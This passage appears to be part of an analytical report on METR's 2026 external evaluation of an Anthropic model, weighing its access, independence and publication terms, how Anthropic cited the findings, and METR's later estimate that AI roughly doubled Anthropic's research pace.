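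| Access | 10 business days through an API | Short: the EU's Code treats 20 as appropriate for most evaluations |
| Independence | The agreement was unpaid | Good on fees, but METR still depended on Anthropic for future access |
| Competence | The test was about AI research, mainly difficult, long tasks | Good: this is METR's main field |
| Publication rights | METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text | Weak |
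| Fit between evidence and conclusion | METR called the work preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds | Task results bear on the first claim much more than on the second |

METR was better funded than most evaluators. In August, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it hardly needed a fee. But it was in the middle of its longer investigation at Anthropic, and the two organisations announced their agreement on employee-level access three weeks after the summary appeared. METR therefore had good reasons to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic that September, although nothing suggests that these reasons changed its findings.

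The note on independence at the top of the summary doesn't list Anthropic's edits, so readers can't tell from it whether the company corrected a mistake, removed a secret or softened a sentence. METR's signature shows that it accepted the final text, but it might have worded the text differently on its own. METR could fix this by also publishing its first draft, with any secrets removed.

The second claim was harder to test. A model's score on five tasks measures only how well it can do certain kinds of research work. How quickly Anthropic's research has been moving depends on how employees use the model and what else slows them down, so an evaluator needs the company's own records to measure it.

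Anthropic relied on METR's work in its *System Card* (2026) for the model and in the assessment under its own safety policy. The *System Card* states that internal measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development in a sustained way, and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination." That is a modest claim, because findings from ten days of testing can be consistent with several different rates of development. The determination was also part of the safety policy assessment, but METR had said that it was not checking compliance with the thresholds in Anthropic's policies.

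Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is easier to misunderstand. In it, Anthropic names METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release, and in the next sentence praises the model's results on the company's own alignment test. A customer could easily think METR had approved the model's alignment, which METR's summary expressly did not assess.

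METR published the results of its longer investigation six weeks later. It estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

This estimate doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong in September. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one, just short of double. At the top of METR's range, the figure would be 2.6 times. The estimate also covers a slightly later period and includes unreleased models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a less cautious reading from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

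METR had much better evidence for its second report, but readers could check less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Infobae, METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

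Outsiders can follow the trend in public models themselves, but that is becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Public models also lag behind the ones a company uses internally. An earlier estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's equivalent figure was higher, at 1.9, because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who correctly repeated the calculation with only public models would therefore probably get a lower figure than METR's.
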